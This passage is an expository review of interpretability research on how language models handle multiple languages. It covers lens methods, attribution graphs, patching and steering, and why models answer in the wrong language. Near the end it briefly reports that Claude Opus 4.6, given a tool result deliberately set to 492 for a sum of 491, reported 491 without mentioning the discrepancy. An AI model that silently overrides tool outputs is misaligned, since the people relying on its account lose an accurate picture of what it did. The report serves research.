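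They used a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It works like the logit lens, but first applies a correction for the layers that the logit lens skips. The researchers calculated this correction from 1,000 text samples:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

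The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The average covers many texts and positions. $W_U$ contains the output vectors of all tokens, so each token has its own direction at every layer. The direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "Spanish" now or later.

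To test what these directions do, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them. If the activity at some position contains 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", the swap leaves 1 of "Spanish" and 5 of "French". Everything outside those two directions stays the same, so the experiment swaps one language label for another without suppressing the model's knowledge of Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short prose passages that never mention which language they are in, each with one of several tasks. They made the swap only on the tokens of the question, leaving the passage itself alone. One Spanish passage gave these results:

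| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

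For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. They ran the experiment on eight passages. When the model had to name the language or use it to work out another fact, its answers followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect on the model's continuations or its detection of inserted sentences.

The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every kind of task, including those where the swap had no effect. Finding the name in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model is using it for the task.

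The change from "Spanish" to "French" is the least surprising result, because the researchers defined the "French" direction by its tendency to produce that word. The changes in author, greeting and currency are more informative, because the model had to derive a different answer from the new label.

The test with the inserted sentence is harder to interpret. If the question tokens carried both labels, one for the passage and one for the insertion, swapping them would still leave two different languages, so the model should answer "Yes" even if it relied on the labels. A better test would replace "Spanish" with "French" without also replacing "French" with "Spanish".

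The continuation result is the clearest sign that writing a language doesn't depend on the label the model uses to name it. The model could still take the language from the unaltered passage and from each Spanish word it had already written. But the passage was equally available when the model had to name the language, and its answer still matched the altered label.

*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face website, interprets this as at least two routes for using the same fact. One supports routine language processing, and the other makes the fact available for reports and flexible reasoning. It adds that the separation isn't absolute, because stronger interventions on J-lens directions, or interventions in later layers, can make the model's text less coherent.

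An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues with British spelling also supports the distinction. When they asked the model for the next word of a passage with British spelling, it supplied "colour", and the dialect's name appeared in the lens at few or no positions in the passage. The name appeared at several positions when they asked the model to identify the dialect.

In the other experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The word "python" became much more prominent in the lens. The researchers also used a separate measure of whether the model represented the code as Python, with the J-lens directions removed. The instruction hardly changed this measure, but real Python code did. The label in the lens can therefore change without a matching change in how the model represents the text.

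So a model's answer about which language it is using is evidence about the label, but not necessarily about the mechanism that selects its words. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in Haiku's arithmetic. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described adding the units and carrying the 1, but its graph showed one path for the approximate sum and another for the last digit.

Haiku's language-detection features might belong to the routine path. They are in the first few layers, and in Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens gives mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers. This is only a guess, because it compares different models.

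The label can also determine the language of a word, as the change from "Hola" to "Bonjour" shows. In that task the model had to identify the language before choosing the greeting. The antonym prompts don't obviously require this step, but when Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小, the word "Chinese" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing that label with "French" would test whether it helps select 大. If the model treats the antonym as an ordinary continuation of Chinese text, the answer should stay in Chinese.

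## How English is favoured as the output language

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared "say large" features promote words in several languages, but not equally. Lindsey and colleagues found two asymmetries that favour English and concluded that English is the model's default output. Other researchers make a stronger claim, that language models do their internal work in English whatever language they read and write. Much of the published evidence for this stronger claim fits the default-output claim equally well.

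### Direct weights to English words

The shared "say large" features in Haiku often had stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Output in other languages depended more on intermediate features such as "say large in French".

In an invented example, the shared features add 3 to the logit of "large" and 1 to the logit of "grand". On an English prompt, the model therefore favours "large". On a French prompt, "say large in French" adds another 4 to the logit of "grand", raising it to 5, above the 3 for "large". Without that addition, the model would favour "large" on the French prompt too. English is the default in the sense that the model needs an extra signal to answer in French but little or none to answer in English.

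A model trained mostly on English text could easily acquire this arrangement, because a shared feature that favoured the English word for a concept would usually be correct. The model would need a correction only when the text was in another language.

If English is the default, removing another language's features should make the model answer in English. Hanna and colleagues found this when they suppressed the Spanish features in Gemma-2 2B, but they tested only one prompt, and Gemma-2 2B is a different model from Haiku. In the Haiku experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one language's detection features with another's instead of removing them, so the English default in Haiku is a prediction from the weights.

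### Suppressing the features that block English

The second asymmetry concerns the features for an opening quotation mark. In the French graph, these features activate "say large in French". The English quotation-mark features, by contrast, have a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English.

The English quotation-mark features seem to work mainly by double inhibition. They suppress other features that lower the logit of the English word "large" and raise the logits of its equivalents in other languages. This weakens the inhibition of "large". The strongest negative edge from one English quotation-mark feature led to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses them in other languages, especially English.

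Suppose that a blocker has an activation of 0.8 and a weight of −1 to "large". It lowers the English logit by 0.8. If the English quotation-mark features contribute −0.5 to the blocker, its activation falls to 0.3 and it lowers the logit by only 0.3. The net gain for "large" is

$$(-0.3) - (-0.8) = +0.5.$$

Multiplying the two negative effects gives the same result: −0.5 × −1 = +0.5. If the blocker also has a weight of +1 to "grand", its contribution to the French word falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The difference between the two words then moves by 1.0 in favour of English, although no feature directly promotes "large".

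French cues therefore add support for the French word, while English cues mostly remove support for the English word's competitors. Lindsey and colleagues base this second asymmetry on the English graph for a single adjective and word it cautiously. Changing the blockers alone would test it directly, but they don't describe such an experiment. Raising the activation of the blocker from the example on an English prompt should make "grand" more likely and "large" less likely.

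### The early evidence from Llama-2

The claim that models work in English is older than the Haiku study. Wendler and colleagues tested it in early 2024 on Llama-2. They used three tasks in which the next word was obvious and belonged to one language:

- Translation: the prompt gave four words with their translations, then a fifth word to translate.
- Repetition: the prompt showed four words, each followed by a copy of itself, then a fifth word to copy.
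- Cloze: the prompt described something, such as a gift that people can also find in gardens, and the model had to supply the word "flower" in the prompt's language.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt and recorded the probability of the correct word and of its English equivalent at every layer. They used 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, excluding German, French and Russian words that began with the same token as the English version. They decided against the tuned lens, a variant trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. The final output on these prompts is never English, so this training could have caused the lens to obscure an English stage.

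On the translation and cloze tasks with Chinese answers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers. This pattern held in all three sizes of Llama-2. On the repetition task, the Chinese word's probability rose together with the English word's or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect this was because they had chosen only single-token Chinese words. In the other languages, the English word still came first on this task, but less clearly than on the other tasks.

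They also measured how much of the activity in each layer concerned output words at all. Their measure, token energy, compares the vector $h$ with the output vectors $u_t$ of all $v$ tokens:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}.$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between $h$ and an output vector. The denominator is the same average for pairs of output vectors. An energy of 20% means that $h$ typically points towards output vectors only a fifth as strongly as they point towards one another. In the largest Llama-2 model, translation into Chinese had three phases:

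| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Language that dominates in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

With 32,000 tokens, complete uncertainty would be an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens shows almost nothing in the first phase. In the second phase it gives an English word high probability, but token energy is still low, so most of the vector consists of something other than a preference for particular output words. This is why Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama-2 works in concepts biased towards English rather than in English itself. However, low token energy shows only that the vector has room for such concepts, and the rest of the vector could also hold context, grammar or the name of the target language.

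### Whole sentences in four open models

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) reached the stronger conclusion in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They argue that the single-word tasks used in 2024 were too limited, so they had models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They gave Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B open-ended prompts built around 72 target words.

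In one study, researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each word a model wrote appeared in the logit lens. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It didn't show English equivalents for "du" and "le". This difference between nouns or verbs and grammatical words was fairly general, at least in Llama and Aya.

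Some words are spelled the same in both languages, like "water" in Dutch and English, and for these the lens can't distinguish the two. Mandarin avoids this problem, so its results are the cleanest:

| Model | Number of training languages listed | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
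| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The models trained on more languages showed English less often. Schut and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain the results, because Mixtral and Llama differ even on French and German, though both were trained on plenty of text in those languages. They suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and showed the least English.

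Their second experiment didn't depend on the lens. They made steering vectors, which push a model towards a topic when added to its activity:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v, \qquad v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate}).$$

The experiment used vectors for the same topic, made from sentences in different languages, to steer text in each output language, with $\gamma$ setting the steering strength. An attempt succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors made from the output language.

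Schut and colleagues argue that if the model has a universal concept space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. The differences they found are their best evidence, and they do count against a perfectly neutral space. But each topic vector is estimated from a small set of sentences. If a model processes English better than Dutch, the English sentences may give a more accurate estimate of a concept that both languages share. The vectors for the same concept were also fairly similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, and part of the remaining difference came from the language of the sentences.

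Their third experiment fits shared concepts better than it fits translation. They asked for capital cities in two languages and mixed the resulting vectors in different proportions. If each vector is the sum of a fact and a language, then

$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch prompt}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English prompt}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}.$$

Schut and colleagues mixed vectors for the same fact in different languages, so changing the proportions changed only the language. As this predicts, mixing didn't significantly reduce accuracy. When they mixed German and English vectors, Llama was more likely to answer in English. They take this as a sign of an English-centred space, but it could equally mean that the fact is shared and English is the default for expressing it.

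### Anthropic's reading

Lindsey and colleagues discuss both studies and place Wendler and colleagues between the two sides, as arguing that representations are multilingual but closest to English. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, especially in the middle layers, and that English is favoured in how those features connect to output words.

Later papers don't always distinguish between these positions. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) cites the Llama-2 study as support for a language-agnostic space. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the same study, along with Schut and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues, as evidence of internal "English-thinking". It also attributes to Lindsey and colleagues the finding that models often use English as the default internal representation. Lindsey and colleagues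 made the narrower claim that English is the default output.

### Why the lens shows English in both cases

The logit lens measures the direct effect of a layer's activity on each word, and shared features in Haiku have stronger direct effects on English words. If the models in the lens studies have the same asymmetry, the lens should show English words before the language-specific output features become active, even if the model never forms an English word.

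In the earlier example, the shared features add 3 to the logit for "large" and 1 to the logit for "grand", so a lens applied at that point gives "large" about 7.4 times the probability of "grand". In later layers, "say large in French" adds 4 to the logit for "grand", which becomes about 7.4 times as probable as "large". The lens would show the same change from English to French if the model had found the English answer and then translated it, so it can't distinguish an English thought from a shared concept that lies closest to English words.

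An experiment with an audio model supports this interpretation of lens results. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), both the recordings and the instructions were in English. The top word was English in 52.6% of 863,770 middle-layer readings and Chinese in 38.5%. On music clips, the idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Chinese word for "music" was the top word on 30% of music clips and only 6% of the others, so the lens wasn't just producing a common token.

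A shared concept that sometimes lies closest to a Chinese word explains this result more simply than the idea that the model thinks in the language of the top word. On that idea, the model would be turning English recordings into Chinese more than a third of the time for no obvious reason. But this is a different kind of model, with its own training data, so the result supports the general point about lenses more than any conclusion about Llama or Haiku.

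Comparing whole activity vectors has a similar weakness. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that activity during reasoning in widely used languages resembled activity on the English versions of the problems. According to the paper, reaching the same correct answer could by itself produce this resemblance. That explanation is less likely for these languages, because the resemblance overall did not differ much between correct and incorrect answers. In languages with less training data, such as Thai, the resemblance was stronger when the answer was correct. Even a strong resemblance wouldn't show that French reasoning follows an English path, because French and English reasoning could both be close to a common path.

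### Moving language and content separately

*How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* used activation patching to look for the concept space that Wendler and colleagues had proposed. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), patching experiments published in 2025 showed that models encode language and concept separately, that they determine the language earlier, and that researchers can change either one without changing the other.

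Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, ran a more detailed test using sentences that a model translates well in one translation direction and poorly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but poorly from Kashmiri into English. Each prompt ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They replaced the vector at this last position in the poor direction with the one from the good direction, one layer at a time.

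A better translation after the replacement could come from the sentence's content or from a general signal about the task. The experiment compared four interventions to distinguish these explanations. The first used the vector for the same sentence, the second the vector for a different sentence, and the third the average over all sentences. The fourth kept the original vector and added the average difference between the two directions. Only the first supplied the content of the sentence under test.

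Their main model was the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. In six pairs of directions, the good direction had English as its target and the poor one had another language. The table gives the gain in similarity to the English reference translation, measured in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based on matching characters and words:

| Source of the new activity | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
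| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average of all sentences | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Average difference, added | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four interventions caused a similar jump, after which 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English. A vector from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so the jump came from the language rather than the content. Adding one fixed direction had the same effect, so English output seems to depend on something fairly simple at this point in the model.

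Content started to matter at layer 17, where the vector from the same sentence gave a gain of 36.1, against 31.8 for one from a different sentence. The change was even clearer on multiple-choice questions about short texts, chosen because the model answered them correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with the vector for the same question, but stayed at 26%, about chance for four options, with the vector for a different question.

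A specific target language other than English was settled only at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though at different layers. This order partly agrees with the 2025 patching results, in which language came before concept. Here, language also came before concept when the target was English, but after it for other target languages.

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, but in these six pairs the prompts that supplied the new vectors explicitly asked for English. The patching results by themselves show only that the model settles on English several layers before it settles on another target language. Qian and Scherrer's evidence that English is also present by default when the prompt asks for another language comes partly from the logit lens, which has the weakness described above.

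The order of events doesn't rule out translation through English either. Between layers 17 and 24, the vector could contain the content in an English form that later layers convert into the target language. But the experiment shows that the signal for English can act without any particular English words. This fits a preferred output language better than a model that has to write an English draft first.

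The researchers could reproduce the English signal's effect with a single direction, but not with any set of sparse autoencoder features. If Haiku has a similar signal, its transcoder may have missed it too, and the double inhibition that Lindsey and colleagues found could be only part of how the model favours English.

Researchers could run a sharper test with the two French words for "light", "clair" and "léger", by copying the middle-layer activity for each into a prompt for a Chinese translation. If the Chinese answers kept the two meanings apart, this would rule out a pivot through the English word "light" alone, but not through an English representation that includes the context.

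### A model without English, and models with more of it

Harrasse and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its features were most multilingual in layers 5 and 6 and less so towards either end, the same pattern as in their models trained with English. A model can therefore develop shared features in its middle layers without training on English.

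The experiment doesn't show what happens when another language dominates, since all four languages had equal shares. A model trained on 90% French and no English would be more informative. If its shared features had stronger direct weights to French words, the default would depend on the most common training language rather than on anything special about English. Other work offers some support for this. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought* groups a 2024 comparison of mainly English and mainly Japanese models with evidence that models work in a space centred on their main training language.

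Harrasse and colleagues also found, in both their own models and Llama-3.2-1B, that dominant languages had fewer high-frequency features, the late features that are active on a large share of one language's tokens. They suggest that English needs fewer of them because it is the default output, as Lindsey and colleagues had proposed. The finding fits the weights in Haiku well. If shared features already favour English words, the model needs fewer additional features to produce them.

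In some graphs for the model trained on 90% English, the group of late English features was missing. Harrasse and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't always rely on English for meaning. The absence could also be another sign that English is the default output, because shared features may have been enough to produce the English word.

The training mix affected how much the other languages overlapped with English. For each non-English language, Harrasse and colleagues calculated what percentage of the features they had classed as specific to it were also classed as specific to English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to 84% in the model trained on 90% English. The overlap among the non-English languages was 89% in the first model, but in the second it was almost the same as their overlap with English.

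When each of the five languages had a 20% share of the data, English had the least in common with the others. It became more central only as its share grew, which suggests that its position comes from the data. Like the 89%, these percentages don't fit the published definition of a language-specific feature, so the trend is meaningful only if the researchers used the same calculation, whatever it was, for every model.

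Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers an "architectural property" that doesn't depend on a dominant language, but they also write that the shared space is "partly driven by training data composition", with English as a point of convergence. These claims are compatible if the first is about whether a shared space forms and the second is about how close it lies to each language. In their experiments, a shared space formed with every mix of languages, and more English in the mix brought the other languages closer to English.

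Even so, the evidence doesn't show that the cause is "architectural". Showing that would require varying the architecture while keeping the data the same. The 4-layer models lacked the rise in the middle layers but were also trained on different text. All the models learned several languages that describe much the same world, which alone could encourage a model to reuse features. The experiment without English supports only the narrower conclusion that sharing doesn't depend on English or on having one dominant language.

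Learning a second language can also change how a model relates English concepts to one another. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared these relations in models trained on English alone and models trained on English and a second language, using concepts that hadn't been used to align the models. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than English-only models with different random starting points differed among themselves. This would be surprising if the bilingual models simply converted the second language into an otherwise unchanged English system.

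## Why answers are worse or come out in the wrong language

Models often answer a question correctly in English but wrongly in Italian or Chinese. This is unexpected if a model handles meaning with shared parts, because a fact learned from English text should then be available in every language the model can read.

Part of this gap comes from the tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined wrong answers on MGSM, a set of school maths problems that people had translated from English. Mistranslated questions caused a significant share of the errors, although models sometimes worked out the intended meaning. Most still answered correctly when one translation had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday". Other errors occurred because the scoring program had trouble extracting the answer from the model's text.

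A model can fail at three points when it answers a question. If someone asks in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model has to get from the Chinese words to the concepts of Canada and a capital, combine these to arrive at Ottawa, and then produce the Chinese name for Ottawa. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a model failed at the last step. Its middle layers identified "Ottawa", but it answered 多伦多, the Chinese name for Toronto. In the word-translation tests of *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), middle layers also often contained the right word in a language other than the target.

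In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) estimated how often each kind of failure occurs. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages, such as the main religion of Thailand, and it answered only 21.3% correctly. They applied the logit lens to the errors. In 21.7% of them, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the model didn't produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never became the lens's top word in either language.

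For the 21.7%, it matters little whether the lens was showing an English word or a shared concept, because either way the model had the answer and failed to express it. The 78.3% are harder to interpret. Some are presumably failures to combine concepts, but others may involve facts that the model can't recall in English either.

Lu and colleagues also asked the model to translate the English answers directly, and it got 56.1% right. It could therefore often translate a word that it had failed to produce when answering a question. To make it use this ability, they calculated the average activity at the last token for translation prompts ($\mathcal{T}$) and for factual questions ($\mathcal{C}$), and added the difference while the model was answering:

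$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \bar{h}_{\mathcal{T}}^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_{\mathcal{C}}^{(\ell)}.$$

Among questions for which the right English answer had appeared in the middle layers, adding this vector at layer 21 raised the share with a correct final answer from 39.56% to 67.74%. This is good evidence of a weak link between concept and word, although the vector may work partly by making English output less likely in general, since the translation prompts asked for words in other languages. A second vector, derived from prompts with worked examples, helped the model retrieve the answer in the first place. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19.04 percentage points.

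### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

Harrasse and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in their small five-language models by finetuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. They made separate versions for Arabic, Chinese and German and compared each with the base model. They reasoned that the features that change as a model improves in a language show what caused its earlier difficulties.

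To compare the features, they took the transcoder they had trained on the base model and trained it further on the finetuned model's activity. A transcoder trained from scratch would have found a new set of features in a different order. This one started from the old features, so each feature in the second set, $f_\ell$, has a counterpart in the first, $f_0$. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair as the cosine of the angle between them:

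$$\cos(f_0, f_\ell) = \frac{f_0 \cdot f_\ell}{\|f_0\|\,\|f_\ell\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Harrasse and colleagues classed a feature as highly changed if its cosine was below 0.5, meaning it had turned more than 60 degrees. The measure ignores length, so a feature that doubled in size without turning would count as unchanged.

Most of the highly changed features were in the late layers, while the features in the first layer hardly changed. In the last layer, the highly changed features consistently raised the probability of words in the finetuning language. Since late layers contain the features that favour a particular language's words, Harrasse and colleagues interpret the changes as repairs to the step from shared concepts to words. Their description of the changes as minor rotations or rescaling doesn't fit, because a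 turn of more than 60 degrees isn't minor and rescaling doesn't affect the cosine.

The parts of a model that change during finetuning weren't necessarily faulty before. Training on Arabic text makes a model more likely to predict Arabic words, so its late features could shift towards Arabic even if they already worked well. Finetuning the same model on more English text would show how much the late layers change when there is little to repair. The transcoder could also have shifted because its training continued, which the researchers could check by training it further on the base model's activations. They report neither comparison.

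The early layers give another reason for caution. After finetuning, they were better at joining word fragments in Arabic and German but worse in Chinese. If finetuning only fixed faults, the base model must have been joining Chinese fragments too much, which seems unlikely. Harrasse and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and suggest that the model relied more on memorisation in Chinese.

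They also examined individual failures with attribution graphs. In the model trained on 90% English, the graph for the Arabic version of *The opposite of "men" is "* lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The group did appear in Arabic in the model trained on 50% English, where Arabic made up 12.5% of the training text instead of 2.5%. Where the model failed, a competing group seemed to copy "men" from the question. Strengthening the men-and-women group and weakening the copying group consistently produced the right answer.

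This suggests a failure to combine concepts, since later layers could use the missing features once the researchers supplied them. However, the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 for one group and from −1 to −30 for the other, and chose the values that worked best. They also corrected an Arabic prompt about football, cycling and baseball by strengthening features labelled "Say Sports". Strengthening those features enough would probably make the model output "sports" whatever had caused the error.

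### How split words hold up the early layers

Even in the model trained on equal amounts of all five languages, English prompts activated the groups needed for the answer more strongly than prompts in the other four languages did. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokeniser, although they had also trained it on equal amounts of each language.

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
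| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Agreement between token and morpheme boundaries | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fragments without meaning | 89% | 58% |

A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word. The tokeniser cuts "reading" into "read" and "ing", both morphemes. It cuts the Arabic "al-radar" ("the radar") into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so the first piece contains the article and one letter of the noun.

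Splitting a word into pieces delays the step from words to concepts, because a piece like "ad" carries almost no information about radar. In Arabic, joining the pieces took up layers 0 to 3, a third of the 12-layer model, which left fewer layers for everything else.

The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections were from its tokens to the groups of features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82). But the researchers calculated these connections from the vectors that enter the first layer, where a fragment would match a concept poorly even if the next layers reassembled the word perfectly. Arabic also had the same shared features in layers 5 and 6 as the other languages. Splitting therefore seems to weaken the signal without preventing the model from reaching the concept.

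The paper gives two accounts of why Arabic words are split so often. In the main text, it refers to a tokeniser bias towards English. In an appendix, it reports that the tokeniser divides its vocabulary fairly and attributes the splitting to the languages themselves. The appendix's account is more convincing. The tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pieces of text. Arabic attaches articles, some prepositions and pronouns to nouns, so one noun has many written forms, each less frequent than the noun as a whole. Training on equal amounts of text in each language doesn't remove this difference.

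At the rates in the table, the same number of tokens also contains about 22% fewer words in Arabic than in English. Arabic words often express more, so the difference in content is probably smaller, but training a model on equal numbers of tokens in each language doesn't necessarily mean training it on equal amounts of content.

### Questions that need two facts

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-hop questions, in which the model needs one fact to find another. When asked for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

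To locate the circuit, the researchers used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. It needs one run with the right answer, $x_r$, and one with a wrong answer, $x_c$. It uses a score like the one Gidi and colleagues calculated, from 0 for the wrong run to 1 for the right one. For each component $n$, with activation $a_n$, the method estimates how far the score would rise if the researchers copied its activation from the right run into the wrong one:

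$$A(n) \approx \nabla_{a_n(x_c)}\,\text{score} \cdot \big(a_n(x_r) - a_n(x_c)\big).$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 in the right run and 1 in the wrong run, and each extra unit raises the score by 0.1. The estimate is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so copying this neuron's activation would restore about a fifth of the difference. A single backward pass gives the estimates for all components. Sun and colleagues then repeated the calculation to find what drove the most important components, and also traced why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

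Many of the important neurons were the same in several languages. For example, one in layer 21 represented the United States, and one in layer 24 was active on both English and Italian text about Washington. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Switching off the top 40 heads reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off random heads barely changed it.

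In the Anna Faris question, the model failed at the step from the actress to her country. An attention head that attended to the "America" neurons in English attended to the "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" neurons equally strongly, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the model has the knowledge in a shared form but fails to access it in some languages.

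The mistaken step to Canada doesn't fully explain the answer, because the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Either the second step also failed, or the model reached Ottawa and then produced the wrong name, as in the example from *Lost in Multilinguality*.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues finetuned only the 40 most important heads. They used 2,000 Japanese examples, drawn from questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. They then tested it on other multi-hop questions in eight languages:

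| Part of the model finetuned | English | Japanese | Average of the other six | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| Whole model | 12.3% | 22.4% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Top 40 heads | 27.4% | 20.3% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| "Bottom-100" heads | 26.7% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17.6% |

Finetuning the top 40 heads raised average accuracy by 3.30 points, a relative gain of about 22%, although the paper's text gives 15%. Finetuning the "Bottom-100", presumably the 100 heads that the analysis ranked least important, raised accuracy by 2.24 points, about two-thirds as much. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on choosing the heads that the researchers identified as faulty.

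The method also didn't narrow the overall gap with English. English gained 4.39 points from the Japanese training, and its lead over the average of the other seven languages grew from 8.8 to 10.0 points. The model may just have become better at this type of question in any language. The more obvious benefit was that general benchmark scores fell by an average of only 0.85 points when the researchers finetuned a few heads, compared with 24.58 when they finetuned the whole model.

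### Replies in the wrong language

A model can also find the right answer but give it in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) found that OLMo-2, an open model, often answered correctly but in English when the expected language shared a script with English. According to the paper, the model represents these languages too much like English, while its connections between English and some other languages are too weak. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model separated the languages more clearly and answered in the right one. One would expect the original error if English is the default output and the signal for the other language is too weak to override it.

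Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model than Haiku 3.5, made the opposite error. They sometimes replied to entirely English prompts in languages such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigated this with a method that describes a model's activity in ordinary text.

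A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, receives a vector $h$ from a single layer and writes a description $z$ of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description that omits something important about the vector makes the reconstruction worse. Because this objective doesn't require readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

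The word "vodka" in one prompt does not fully explain why the model replied in Russian, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English and inferred the user's first language from weak cues.

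The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some finetuning prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the prompt's original language and reply in it. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that these data caused the replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write more cautiously that the data corroborated their hypothesis. They don't describe retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would be the direct test.

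A natural language autoencoder describes the activity at one layer and token. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't show which features caused that activity or how it affected later layers. The verbaliser that writes the descriptions is a language model, and it made many false claims about the prompts. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true, which makes the repeated references to Russian more credible.

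Even if the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, that representation may not have caused it to write Russian. When Gurnee and colleagues changed Sonnet 4.5's internal label from "Spanish" to "French", the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The steps from the inferred language to the Russian words remain untraced, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the language switches using the altered prompt and the training data rather than an attribution graph. They did use a graph for another fault in Opus 4.6. They had rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

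## What attribution graphs leave out and can get wrong

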